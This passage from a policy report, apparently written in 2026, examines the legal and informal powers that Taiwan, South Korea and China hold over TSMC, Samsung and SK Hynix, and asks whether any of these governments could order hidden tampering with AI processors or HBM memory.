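The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia processors to China (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that carrying out the bill would cost the government $12 million by 2031.

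On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Neither chamber had held a final vote by 4 December, but the measure will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

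The duties would fall mainly on the companies that export the chips. Exporters and licence holders would have 180 days to add location checks, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate version as introduced. They would also have to tell the Commerce Department if someone tampered with a chip or moved it. For an Nvidia processor, Nvidia would design the feature and be responsible for it. If the feature needed new circuits, TSMC would make them like any other part of the design.

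Faisal reports that Nvidia will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. The customers know about the software, and Nvidia can install it without any change at the foundry.

The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China also places its duties on exporters. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept its presumption of denial for restricted chips shipped to China directly from other countries, so exporters must bring them to the United States for testing. A laboratory there checks whether the chips' processing power, memory and connection speeds match the licence application. A chip with a trojan could pass, because a trojan need not affect any of those figures. The exporter must also explain any change to the model's specifications since its launch, but a company hiding a change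 to the circuits would be very unlikely to disclose it.

### China's questions about the H20

China reacted to proposed location checks before Congress had voted on them. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful processor designed for the Chinese market. The US government had just allowed H20 sales to resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that unnamed American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

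Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that any hidden control would be a weakness hackers could find, and that there was no safe way to limit its use to the right people. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US government promoted in 1993 and abandoned after researchers found flaws.

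The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. China also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases of the H20, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese processors, so the accusation is poor evidence that anyone had altered the chip. But the concern about tracking had some basis. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of servers with AI chips to catch smugglers. Investigators hid the trackers in the packaging, and sometimes inside the servers, without changing the chips.

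Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, and Nvidia reportedly told some suppliers to stop work on it. Nvidia lost sales over a backdoor that nobody had shown to exist. TSMC, which made the H20's processor, could expect much worse if a customer found a real backdoor.

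## Taiwan's powers over TSMC

Taiwan's government can deal with TSMC directly, whereas the United States has to put pressure on it through its suppliers, subsidiaries and licences. The Taiwanese government has jurisdiction over most of TSMC's fabs and staff, owns some of its shares and decides which of its products need an export permit. But most of the government's legal powers concern where chips, money and know-how may go, and none explicitly covers the circuits inside a customer's chip.

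### One seat on the board

Park's *Law as a Silicon Shield* traces TSMC to the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory that supported the company when it opened as a public–private joint venture. The state put in nearly half of the original capital but has since sold most of its shares. Its National Development Fund, which answers to the cabinet, holds about 6.4% of the company and one seat on the board, which had ten members after the 2024 election. Kung Ming-hsin, now the economic affairs minister, used to hold that seat.

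The fund's board seat gives the government early notice of large investments and a chance to object. The other directors can easily outvote the fund's representative, and most of them are independent of the company's management and the state. Boards don't handle design files or masks. A representative who wanted a chip altered would have to raise it in front of several foreign directors or approach managers privately, which the government could do without a board seat.

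### Export permits

Under the Foreign Trade Act, companies need a permit from the Ministry of Economic Affairs to export "strategic high-tech commodities", which include goods with both civilian and military uses. The ministry decides case by case and keeps a blacklist of foreign companies, to which it added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025.

Taipei has also used chip exports in a diplomatic dispute. In September 2025, after South Africa downgraded Taiwan's office there, Taipei announced that 47 kinds of product, including chips, would need approval before being exported to South Africa. It suspended the plan within days, after South Africa offered talks. Taipei is therefore willing to threaten something close to a cutoff order, at least against a small market.

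Taiwan's rules on exporting AI chips to China have been looser than American rules. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align with US* (2026) reported in June that Taiwan did not treat unauthorised sales of AI chips to China as a crime. In October Kung said that the government would add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reported that anyone who then smuggled them to China could face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500 or both.

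The Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the controls might cover customers throughout China, not only blacklisted companies. Kung gave no starting date. Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal* reports that the ministry was still "reviewing supporting measures" on 6 December 2026 and did not describe them.

Kung linked the plan to commitments in Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the ministry wants to align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule. A researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) argued that Taipei should use older American listings to find gaps in its own controls, but should not adopt every listing automatically.

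If the plan takes effect, Taiwanese prosecutors could investigate shipments that BIS can now punish only from abroad. That would make cutoff orders easier to enforce, but it would not give either government more power over how TSMC makes chips.

### The law on core technologies

In 2022 Taiwan amended its National Security Act to protect the trade secrets of "national core key technologies". These technologies include chipmaking processes of 14 nanometres and below. Stealing such secrets for a foreign country, China or a hostile force, or using them without permission on its behalf, is punishable by five to twelve years in prison. A related offence with a lighter penalty covers people who intend the secrets for use abroad.

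In August 2025 prosecutors used the law to charge three people with stealing secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, allegedly to help the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron. Japan is friendly to Taiwan, so prosecutors evidently don't use the law only against Chinese spies.

The act could hinder a tampering order from another government. If an American or Chinese agency persuaded a TSMC engineer to alter a chip, the engineer would probably have to use the company's process secrets without permission. TSMC's lawyers could tell the foreign government that staff might go to prison for doing the work. But the act wouldn't protect staff from a tampering order by Taiwan's own government, which isn't a foreign power. The Trade Secrets Act separately protects the customer's design, and it has no obvious exception for a secret change that officials want.

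### Keeping the newest process at home

Taiwan also reviews its companies' overseas investments. Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Act used to require approval mainly for investments above NT$1.5 billion. Taipei Times (2025) reported that under an amendment passed in April 2025, companies also need approval for investments in certain countries, industries or technologies. Officials can consider national security, economic development, Taiwan's international obligations and labour law.

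Yih (2026), in *The Case Against the Proposed Chip Security Act in Taiwan*, adds that the reform raised penalties and let regulators impose corrective measures after an investment has gone ahead. In serious cases, they can order the company to sell the investment. The amendment became law on 7 May 2025, but under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025), the cabinet decides when Article 22 takes effect. Press reports said this was expected by the end of 2025. Yih treats the wider review as already in effect.

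The best-known use of this power is a rule that keeps TSMC's newest process in Taiwan. It has appeared in two versions:

- **N-1.** TSMC may use a process abroad if it is at least one generation behind the newest in Taiwan. Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed this version in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*.
- **N-2.** The process must be at least two generations behind. The technology site 3dtested describes this stricter version, which officials discussed later.

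It isn't clear which version applies now. The amendment is general, as Heise's *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US* notes, and leaves officials to set conditions on particular investments. The two formulas therefore seem to be policies for handling applications rather than limits in the statute. Taiwan also restricted the newest process before the amendment. J.W. Kuo, then economic affairs minister, had told legislators that TSMC could not make 2-nanometre chips overseas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese law prevents TSMC from producing 2nm chips overseas*.

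The result also depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC's A16 process is a version of its 2-nanometre technology that supplies power through the back of the chip. The table shows the newest process TSMC could use in Arizona once A16 is in production in Taiwan.

| How officials classify A16 | Under N-1 | Under N-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same generation as 2 nm | 3 nm | 5 nm family, including 4 nm |
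| A new generation | 2 nm | 3 nm |

TSMC's working 4-nanometre fab in Arizona passes in every case. The 3-nanometre production planned there for 2027 fails only if officials choose N-2 and also count A16 as part of the 2-nanometre generation. Officials could easily choose N-2, the stricter-sounding rule, and still approve the 3-nanometre production by counting A16 as a separate generation.

So far the ministry has approved TSMC's investments in America. In July it approved another $20 billion for the company's Arizona subsidiary to spend on fabs and advanced packaging, according to 中央社's *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026). Newtalk's *台積電赴美投資核准達440億美元 經部：預期持續送件審查* (2026) reports seven approvals since December 2020, worth $44 billion in total. That is far below the $265 billion TSMC has publicly promised to invest in the United States, but the ministry reviews only the capital TSMC puts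 into its subsidiary, not everything the subsidiary spends.

TSMC still has many applications to make, which gives Taipei some leverage. Officials could delay the next one until the company did them a favour, much as American officials could delay a tool licence. But a delay would anger Washington, which wants the fabs built.

### The opposition's chip security law

The Kuomintang (KMT), Taiwan's largest opposition party, wants tighter control over where chipmakers invest and has proposed a chip security law, unrelated to the American Chip Security Act. The KMT had not announced the law's text by August 2026, but its legislators had suggested that some overseas investments should need the legislature's approval in advance. The proposal reflects a fear that Taiwan will lose its "silicon shield", the protection it is supposed to get from other countries' dependence on its chips.

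Yih thinks legislators should not decide individual cases. Taiwan's constitution gives them the power to make general laws and gives the cabinet the job of applying them. A procedural law gives a company that applies to the ministry a right to notice and a hearing, but that law doesn't bind the legislature. If legislators refused an investment, it is unclear which court would hear an appeal. Yih also doubts that a legislature, which is designed for public bargaining, can judge trade secrets and fast-moving technology.

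Yih's strongest argument is that the legislature's existing approval powers check other parts of government, while a vote on TSMC's next factory would have the legislature supervise a private company. The KMT could meet most of these objections by writing stricter criteria into law and leaving the ministry to apply them, which is what Yih recommends.

Even the KMT's version would not help a government that wanted to alter chips, because it concerns where factories are located and a vote in the legislature would be public.

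### Emergency decrees and requisition

If the cabinet agrees, Taiwan's president can issue an emergency decree to avert imminent danger to the state or the people, or to deal with a serious economic crisis. The president must submit the decree to the legislature within ten days, and it lapses at once if legislators reject it.

A decree can include "all necessary measures", which is much broader than any power in the export or investment laws. President Lee Teng-hui issued the most recent one in September 1999, after an earthquake killed more than 2,400 people. It let the authorities requisition empty land and houses, rescue equipment, vehicles, ships and aircraft. Requisition means taking or using property temporarily, so the owners kept their title.

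The All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act, first passed in 2001, organises preparations for a war or disaster. It divides mobilisation into two stages:

1. In the preparation stage, which covers peacetime, ministries plan what they would need and survey who has it. The defence ministry administers the act, and the economic affairs ministry prepares for the supply of goods. During exercises, the authorities can requisition private property and the people who operate it, but must pay compensation.
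2. The implementation stage begins when war or another emergency has broken out or is about to, and the president orders mobilisation by emergency decree. The government can then direct private resources towards defence, emergency relief and basic needs.

If the army needed processors for its drones during such an emergency, the government could probably require TSMC to make them ahead of other orders, and might requisition equipment or production capacity to do it. It would have a weaker case for secretly altering processors that an American customer had ordered for a data centre in Texas, because the change would not help supply Taiwan's forces.

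In February 2023 the defence ministry published draft amendments to the mobilisation act. They would have required local governments and the news media to cooperate once the act was activated, and let the central government control information networks, including online media, publishers and television channels. Critics objected that the draft did not clearly define the preparation stage, so a government might use these powers to limit press freedom in peacetime. Others feared that the state would send young people to fight or make weapons.

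One opposition legislator called the draft "a blank check". Premier Chen Chien-jen blamed miscommunication but had the ministry take the draft down and revise it, the Taipei Times reported. The dispute did not noticeably involve chip factories, but it shows how quickly a proposal for wider peacetime powers can become a public fight in Taiwan, a democracy that was under martial law until 1987.

### Would any of these laws cover a secret change?

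The Taiwanese law closest to a technical access requirement is the Communication Security and Surveillance Act, which requires telecoms operators to have systems that can support lawful interception. TSMC is not a telecoms operator, even if its chips are used in telephone exchanges.

Officials could try to make tampering a condition of an export permit or investment approval. The Foreign Trade Act lets them decide whether a product may leave Taiwan, and Article 22 lets them put conditions on an investment, but neither clearly lets them order TSMC to alter a product without telling its buyer. Such a condition would have little to do with the investment, and TSMC could challenge it in an administrative court. The challenge would expose the demand unless the court kept it sealed.

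An emergency decree offers a better legal argument because its wording could be very broad. A government lawyer might argue that a trojan was a necessary measure against an invader. This argument is at least plausible for chips going to China's armed forces, but it is very weak for chips going to a neutral or friendly customer, and it isn't available in ordinary peacetime. The decree would be public, but officials could classify an instruction issued under it, and Taiwan punishes people who disclose state secrets.

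### The data that Washington asked for in 2021

A US request for chip data in September 2021 tested whether Taiwan's government would protect TSMC from another government. During a worldwide chip shortage, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's department sent chipmakers a questionnaire about their inventories, unfilled orders and delivery times. The department also asked them to name the three largest customers for each product and estimate each customer's share of sales. Companies had until 8 November to reply.

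The questions about customers alarmed TSMC. Apple doesn't want its competitors to know how many chips it has ordered, and a buyer who learns that another customer has cancelled an order can bargain for a lower price. TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, promised that the company would not disclose sensitive information, especially about customers.

Taiwan's government politely sided with TSMC. The economic affairs minister, Wang Mei-hua, pointed out that the request was voluntary, and her ministry offered help to companies that received unreasonable demands. Officials also stressed that Taiwan's law protects trade secrets, but they neither forbade TSMC to answer nor threatened to retaliate against the United States.

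TSMC replied a few days before the deadline with one public file and two confidential ones. It said the confidential files left out customers' data. Outsiders can't check that, but the Commerce Department accepted the responses it got. In January 2022 the department published combined findings from more than 150 companies. For instance, chip buyers' typical stocks had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021.

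TSMC appears to have succeeded in withholding customer details, its main concern, but it is harder to tell how much Taipei helped. Other chipmakers also withheld these details, Washington never used the Defense Production Act, and the department mainly wanted to locate the shortages. Taipei supported a refusal that was already lawful and didn't have to defy an American order.

The United States later got some customer information through the quarterly reports required by the foundry rule. Reporting that had been voluntary under the questionnaire was now, in effect, a condition for shipping some chips without a licence, and Taipei did not stop it. Taipei's protection seems to work against requests, but much less well against rules backed by US control of TSMC's tools.

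### How close are TSMC and the state?

Much of the evidence suggests that Taipei defers to TSMC. The company's board approves an American investment before the company applies to the Ministry of Economic Affairs, Newtalk reports. When President Trump claimed in October 2026 that a Taiwanese chip company was investing $500 billion in America, the ministry replied that it respected companies' global plans and that TSMC should explain the details, according to 三立新聞網's *川普稱台晶片公司投資美國5千億美元 經部：以公司說明為宜*.

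Other evidence suggests that TSMC and the state work closely on security. The state helped found TSMC, and its prosecutors pursue people who steal from the company. According to a commentary in Taiwan News, TSMC shares information with Taiwan's intelligence and security agencies and coordinates its incident response plans with them. The commentary gives no source for this and isn't entirely reliable, since it repeats a claim that TSMC's board consists of Taiwanese citizens, although most of the directors elected in 2024 were foreigners. Some cooperation is still very likely, because Chinese spies threaten both the company and the state.

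The two views fit together fairly well. Taipei lets TSMC choose its customers and most of its investments, and works closely with it to stop secrets from leaking. Officials could discreetly ask for tampering through the security staff who regularly talk to the intelligence agencies. But this cooperation is meant to assure customers that their designs are safe in Taiwan, and a request to alter those designs would use it against them.

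### What Taipei could do with a tampering order

Of the five things a tampering order needs, access is the one Taiwan's government could most easily get. It can reach the engineers who prepare masks in Hsinchu, the staff who run the newest fabs and the workers who package Nvidia's processors, including processors made in Arizona. No other government has as much of the manufacturing process on its territory.

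The Taiwanese government's legal authority over TSMC is weak in peacetime, but it could make informal threats. TSMC builds many of its fabs on land in government-run science parks and buys most of its electricity from a state-owned utility. Officials could hold up a building permit or a power connection without mentioning chips. But this would hurt Taiwan's largest company and most important export, so TSMC's managers might reasonably doubt that officials would sustain the threat.

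Taiwan's government would find it no easier than other governments to get technical help or check the work. The state's laboratory has chip specialists, but they don't necessarily understand an Nvidia processor any better than TSMC's engineers do.

Secrecy would be even harder, because Taiwan has a competitive press and opposition parties have controlled the legislature since 2024. Yih notes that this majority has limited the government's ability to withhold information from legislators on intelligence or other secrecy grounds. An opposition politician who discovered that the government was endangering TSMC's business would have strong reason to reveal it.

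If Taiwan were caught making TSMC tamper with chips, it could lose the support of the United States, its most important ally, as well as customers. Taiwan depends on American weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks. Most of TSMC's revenue comes from companies based in North America, so a trojan in all its AI processors would go mainly into products sold by American firms. Altering only Chinese orders would reduce the risk of losing American support, but it would still alarm TSMC's other customers.

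Taiwan would more plausibly try to get TSMC to tamper with chips if the United States asked it to. American officials have power over TSMC's tools but little access to its Taiwanese fabs. Taiwan's government has that access but little reason of its own to use it, though it might agree to pressure TSMC in return for weapons or a firmer promise of protection. The target would most likely be a Chinese customer, and the two governments already block many of the advanced chips that such a customer could buy.

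## South Korea's powers over Samsung and SK Hynix

South Korea's government would have an advantage over Taiwan's, because Samsung and SK Hynix know the designs of their memory chips better than TSMC knows those of its customers' chips. But altered memory is less useful than an altered processor, especially for stealing data.

### The base die and who makes it

The memory in an HBM stack is DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Vertical wiring through the silicon connects the DRAM dies to the base die, according to an SK Hynix announcement on TechPowerUp. Nenni's *SK Hynix Leads in HBM4 Progress* describes the base die as a controller between the processor and the memory. To read part of a model's weights, a GPU sends a request to the base die, which fetches the data from the DRAM die that holds it.

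Memory makers used to produce base dies on their own DRAM lines. TrendForce explains that SK Hynix and Samsung moved to foundry processes with HBM4, the newest generation in mass production, because those processes make faster logic that uses less power. The table combines that account with a later one from TrendForce, *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026).

| Memory maker | Base dies up to HBM3E | Base dies for HBM4 |
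|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Own DRAM lines | TSMC, 12-nanometre class |
| Samsung | Own DRAM lines | Own foundry, 4-nanometre |
| Micron | Own DRAM lines | Own DRAM lines, with a move to TSMC expected for HBM4E |

Nvidia's GB300 uses HBM3E, so TSMC has no part in making its memory. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses HBM4.

TSMC makes the base die for SK Hynix's HBM4 stack, most likely in Taiwan, and SK Hynix makes the DRAM dies in Korea and assembles the stack. Taiwan's government could therefore put pressure on TSMC, and South Korea's on SK Hynix, before the stack reaches the processor.

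Seoul could have SK Hynix's dies altered more easily than Taipei could. SK Hynix, like Nvidia, could hide a circuit in its own design file without telling TSMC. For Taipei to make the same change, TSMC would have to alter SK Hynix's design and hope that SK Hynix's engineers didn't notice when they tested the dies. An order from Seoul to Samsung would need even less foreign help, because Samsung can make the entire stack in Korea.

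Both arrangements may change. SK Hynix is reportedly considering Intel for some base dies in the next generation, HBM4E, though it told reporters that parts of the story were untrue. It also has a design team in San Jose, California, that works on base dies with American customers. According to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026), SK Hynix's packaging plant in Indiana should start mass production in the second half of 2029. A single stack could then fall under American jurisdiction as well as Korean and Taiwanese.

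### What altered memory could do

Memory could be nearly as useful for sabotage as a processor. A GPU can't work without its HBM, so a stack that stopped on command would stop the GPU too. Altered memory could also return wrong data. Processors check for memory errors and would catch many crude changes, but an engineer who knew how those checks worked might be able to evade them.

Altered memory would be much less useful for spying. A memory stack holds a model's weights while the model runs, but it has no network connection of its own and normally exchanges data only with the processor beside it. A spy would need a second weakness, in the processor or its software, to get the weights out of the data centre. If the processor encrypted its data before storing it, the memory would hold nothing readable. Memory also doesn't control who may run a program, although altered memory could undermine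 that control by changing the data it relies on.

### Laws on technology leaving Korea

Korea's strictest chip laws aim to stop companies and their employees from giving technology to foreigners. The older law, the South Korean Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy's *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023), protects "national core technology", meaning technology that could seriously harm the country's security or economy if it leaked abroad. A company that developed such technology with state research money needs the industry minister's approval to transfer it to a foreign company. If the company used only its own money, it must report the transfer in advance, and the minister can stop it on security grounds.

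The *Act on Special Measures* (2022), which covers "national high-tech strategic industries", is stricter because it requires approval for any export of a designated strategic technology, whoever paid for the research. SK Hynix would need the minister's permission to transfer an advanced DRAM process to a Japanese partner, even if it had never received a subsidy. Certain foreign mergers and joint ventures also need the minister's approval, and the minister can attach conditions.

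Both laws control know-how. Selling a finished memory chip doesn't teach the buyer how to make it, so neither law is a natural basis for a cutoff order. Seoul would instead use the Foreign Trade Act, which requires permits to export strategic goods.

Like Taiwan's law on core technologies, these laws could hinder a tampering order from another government. Under the *Act on Special Measures*, anyone who steals strategic technology for use abroad faces at least five years in prison.

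The laws also bring Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) into regular contact with the chipmakers. A company that suspects a leak of core technology must report it to the industry minister and the NIS, which then investigate. The *Enforcement Decree of the Act on Special Measures* (2022) puts the NIS director on the committee that oversees strategic industries, and the deputy director on the committee that reviews which technologies to designate. According to Chambers, amendments in December 2024 also let authorities require a company to get an official ruling on whether it holds core technology.

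The intelligence service would therefore know whom to approach at Samsung or SK Hynix. But its legal job in these cases is to protect the companies' technology, and neither law lets it direct how they design chips.

### Orders to produce and supply

Article 10 of the *Act on Special Measures* lets the government adjust companies' production and supply plans for up to six months, including by putting domestic customers first. It applies when a disaster or a sudden change in international trade threatens both the supply of strategic products and the wider economy.

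Suppose a trade war left Korean data centres without memory. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The industry minister consults the other ministries concerned.
2. The strategic industries committee, which the prime minister chairs, discusses the plan, and so does the cabinet.
3. The minister publishes the details, the duration and the reasons.
4. SK Hynix sends some of its output to Korean buyers first. The state may pay some of the cost.

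The strongest legal argument for ordering tampering would probably rest on the last item in Article 10, which allows "other matters" that the committee considers necessary for emergency supply, but a hidden circuit would not help supply, and the minister would have to announce the measure. The act's penalty provisions, as amended in December 2022, list no punishment for refusing an adjustment. The fine for obstructing an inspection is at most 10 million won, or several thousand dollars.

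Other laws contain similar powers. Korea's supply chain law provides for emergency adjustments and compensates companies for losses, according to the IEA's *Framework Act on Supply Chain Stabilisation Support for Economic Security*. In March 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, the government used an older law, the Price Stabilization Act, to make face-mask producers deliver 80% of their output to public distributors. Seoul can therefore take control of a private company's output quickly, though the mask order was public and everyone wanted the masks to work.

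In wartime the state could go further. The Emergency Preparedness Act lets ministries survey companies' resources and plan wartime production before a conflict begins. The Requisition Act lets the military requisition private goods and facilities for its operations, with compensation. As in Taiwan, the military could use such powers to get chips for itself, but they would be a poor basis for altering chips made for a foreign customer.

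| Law | Exports | Production | Hidden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial technology protection act | Minister can stop transfers of core technology | No power | No power |
| *Act on Special Measures* | Minister must approve transfers of strategic technology | Government can adjust plans for six months | No clear power, and adjustments are public |
| Foreign Trade Act | Government can refuse permits for strategic goods | No power | No clear power |
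| Price Stabilization Act | Government can restrict exports in a shortage | Government can direct output in a shortage | No clear power |
| Requisition Act | No general power | Military can take goods and facilities in wartime | Very doubtful for a foreign customer's chips |

The president can issue emergency orders with the force of law during major hostilities, but only if the National Assembly can't meet. The Assembly must approve them afterwards, or they lapse. The Assembly has shown it will resist a president who claims emergency powers. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, legislators voted within about three hours to end it, and he lifted it before morning.

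### When officials give orders without a law

Under the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (1987), the state needs a statute to restrict people's rights, and it must pay just compensation if it takes or uses their property. Article 126 forbids the state to control the management of private companies, unless a statute allows it for urgent needs of defence or the economy. An order for Samsung to alter its memory chips would almost certainly be unconstitutional if no statute authorised it.

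Samsung might obey a government order even if no law authorised it. In 1985, under the military-backed president Chun Doo-hwan, the finance minister had a bank break up Kukje, a large business group. The minister drafted the plan that the bank issued as its own press release. The Constitutional Court ruled in *Case on the Dissolution of Kukje Group* (1993) that the minister's intervention was unconstitutional because no statute authorised it.

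The ruling came eight years after the group disappeared. The founder sued to recover shares in one of its main companies, but another court held that the sale contract was still valid. He did win back 1.3 million shares in a finance company because the original owner had handed them over under duress. A chipmaker could likewise win in court long after the altered chips had gone to customers.

More recently, in 2015 and early 2016, Samsung, SK and other business groups gave about 77 billion won to two foundations connected to a friend of President Park Geun-hye. The Constitutional Court removed Park from office in March 2017 and found that she had violated the companies' property rights and freedom to run their businesses. Criminal courts later convicted her of bribery and abuse of authority.

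The donations are probably the best evidence that a Korean president can get the two groups to do something improper by asking privately. The groups may have been hoping for favours as well as acting out of fear. But giving money is quick and easy, and the donations didn't harm the groups' customers. Journalists were reporting on the foundations within a year of the first one's creation.

Officials who make such a request now risk prosecution. Abuse of authority is a crime in South Korea, and the Constitutional Court has upheld the provision, The Asia Business Daily reported. The offence includes making a private person do something the law doesn't require. An engineer or executive who received an illegal tampering order could therefore report it to prosecutors.

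### Pardons, investments and a strike

Samsung and SK are family-led business groups, known as chaebol, and the leaders of both have relied on presidential pardons. A court convicted SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, of embezzlement in 2013, and President Park pardoned him in 2015. Samsung's Lee Jae-yong went to prison for bribery in the corruption scandal involving Park, left on parole in August 2021 and received a pardon from President Yoon a year later. The government justified Lee's pardon by saying he could help the economy.

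A president could in theory offer a pardon or threaten an investigation to get secret help. No public evidence links either man's pardon to a request about chips. Lee's position is safer now because the Supreme Court upheld his acquittal in a separate fraud case in July 2025.

The government's influence today is easier to see in the companies' investment plans. A photograph in The Business Times' *South Korea unveils ambitious tech plan* (2026) shows President Lee Jae-myung presenting a national technology plan in June 2026 with both chairmen beside him. The two groups' chipmaking units promised 4,755 trillion won, about $3 trillion, to support the government's regional development plans. Within days they also faced pressure to share their "excess profits", according to *Chipmakers face pressure to share 'excess profits' despite investment pledge* (Nam, 2026).

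The government can offer the companies support in return for cooperation, and officials could quietly withhold some of it. Large companies can deduct 20% of what they spend on chip plants from their taxes. A new law supporting the industry took effect in August 2026, and the industry ministry planned a team to help chipmakers with problems at their sites, Financial News reported in *Government to Launch 'Semiconductor Innovation Support Team' Next Month* (2026). But the economy depends so heavily on the two companies that they can also resist government pressure.

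That dependence was obvious in May 2026, when Samsung's union planned to strike from the 21st. Quartz (2026) reported that Prime Minister Kim Min-seok warned that damage could reach 100 trillion won if Samsung had to throw away unfinished wafers. He threatened to use a labour law that lets the government stop a strike for 30 days.

Under this law, strikers must return to work at once, and a state commission can impose a settlement if talks fail. Governments had used it only four times since 1963, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Hints at Invoking 'Last Resort' Emergency Mediation Authority*. Unions objected that using it would violate the constitutional right to strike. In the end, the labour minister joined the negotiations in person, and the two sides reached a tentative deal eight hours before the deadline, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute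 wage deal with labor union* (2026).

The strike law is the South Korean government's most direct peacetime power over Samsung's production-line workers. But the government can only use it to send them back to their normal work, and ministers hesitated to do so.

### Seoul between Washington and Beijing

South Korea has often protected its companies from American rules by cooperating with the United States. It adopted export controls similar to the American ones after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In return, the United States exempted Korean exports from a foreign direct product rule aimed at Russia, but Korean companies had to follow Korean restrictions with much the same effect.

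Seoul has been less willing to pass on informal American requests. In 2023, when China restricted purchases from Micron, the press reported that Washington wanted Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from taking over Micron's Chinese sales. A Korean vice-minister said publicly that the companies would make their own decisions. This suggests Washington couldn't count on Seoul to enforce a secret request to tamper with chips, though officials may have told the companies something different in private.

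Korean diplomacy also helped the companies get temporary permission to bring American tools into their Chinese plants, but couldn't make it permanent. Lee reports that SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm dropped its New York investment in December 2026, after the dispute over tools for the Dalian plant.

American pressure has since grown. On 3 December the US Trade Representative proposed considering extra duties of up to 25% on Korean products, and complained that two Korean companies hold more than 70% of the DRAM market. The next day President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300% on companies that don't build in the United States. The Trade Representative's proposal takes account of existing trade commitments, so Korea's 2025 agreement may give the chipmakers some protection.

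Seoul has had trouble protecting its companies from China too. In 2017 the South Korean group Lotte gave up a golf course so that the government could install an American missile defence system there. China closed dozens of Lotte's supermarkets, officially over matters such as fire safety, and Lotte sold its Chinese stores the following year. Samsung and SK Hynix have far more to lose in China. If Beijing caught either company altering memory chips for Seoul or Washington, that company could expect much harsher treatment than Lotte received.

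Beijing is also trying to take advantage of Korean frustration with Washington. In November 2026 the state-run Global Times urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure, according to *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026).

### Could Seoul get the memory altered?

The South Korean government has better access than Taiwan's to people who could tamper with the chips. Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory designers are mostly in Korea, and so are the fabs that make their HBM. The companies would need technical help mainly if the change had to work with a weakness in Nvidia's processor, because Nvidia keeps many details of its processor secret.

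Checking the result would be harder. Korea has many memory experts, but a large share of them work for the two companies or used to. The intelligence service would have to find specialists who could judge the design independently and wouldn't warn their former colleagues.

The main legal obstacle is that the government lacks the authority to order tampering. Officials might succeed by informally threatening a chairman who feared prosecution, but they would be committing a crime. Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, and prosecutors have often investigated them afterwards. Altered memory stacks could still be running in data centres when a new government examined its predecessor's records.

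The companies' workers and investors would add to the risk that a secret order is exposed. Samsung's union grew from about 6,300 members in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026, and has shown it will confront both management and ministers. SK Hynix listed shares on Nasdaq in July 2026, so it has to tell American investors about serious risks to its business. The company would struggle to leave out an order that could make Nvidia stop buying from it.

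Seoul also has little reason of its own to take these risks. Most Korean-made HBM goes into processors for American firms, and Korea relies on the United States for its defence. Washington might ask for help against a Chinese buyer, but it has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024, so altered memory would face the same licensing problem as altered processors.

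## China's powers over foreign-owned fabs on its soil

Taiwan and South Korea have the fabs that matter most for AI, but their governments have weak legal powers over those fabs in peacetime. China's government has much broader powers over companies on its territory, and TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all run plants there. None of those plants makes advanced AI processors or HBM.

### What the plants make

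Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes NAND flash, memory that keeps its data when the power is off. SK Hynix makes flash in Dalian and DRAM in Wuxi. TSMC's Nanjing plant makes logic chips on 16- and 28-nanometre processes, which are several generations old.

| Plant | Product | Approximate share of the company's output | Possible use in an AI server outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | Flash | 40% of its flash | Storage drives |
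| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM, but not HBM | 40% of its DRAM | Memory for the central processor |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | Flash | A fifth to a third of its flash | Storage drives |
| TSMC, Nanjing | Older logic chips | 3% of its capacity | Small support chips |

The shares for the Korean companies are outside estimates from recent years. Samsung has roughly a third of the world's flash market, so its Xi'an plant alone probably makes about an eighth of the world's flash.

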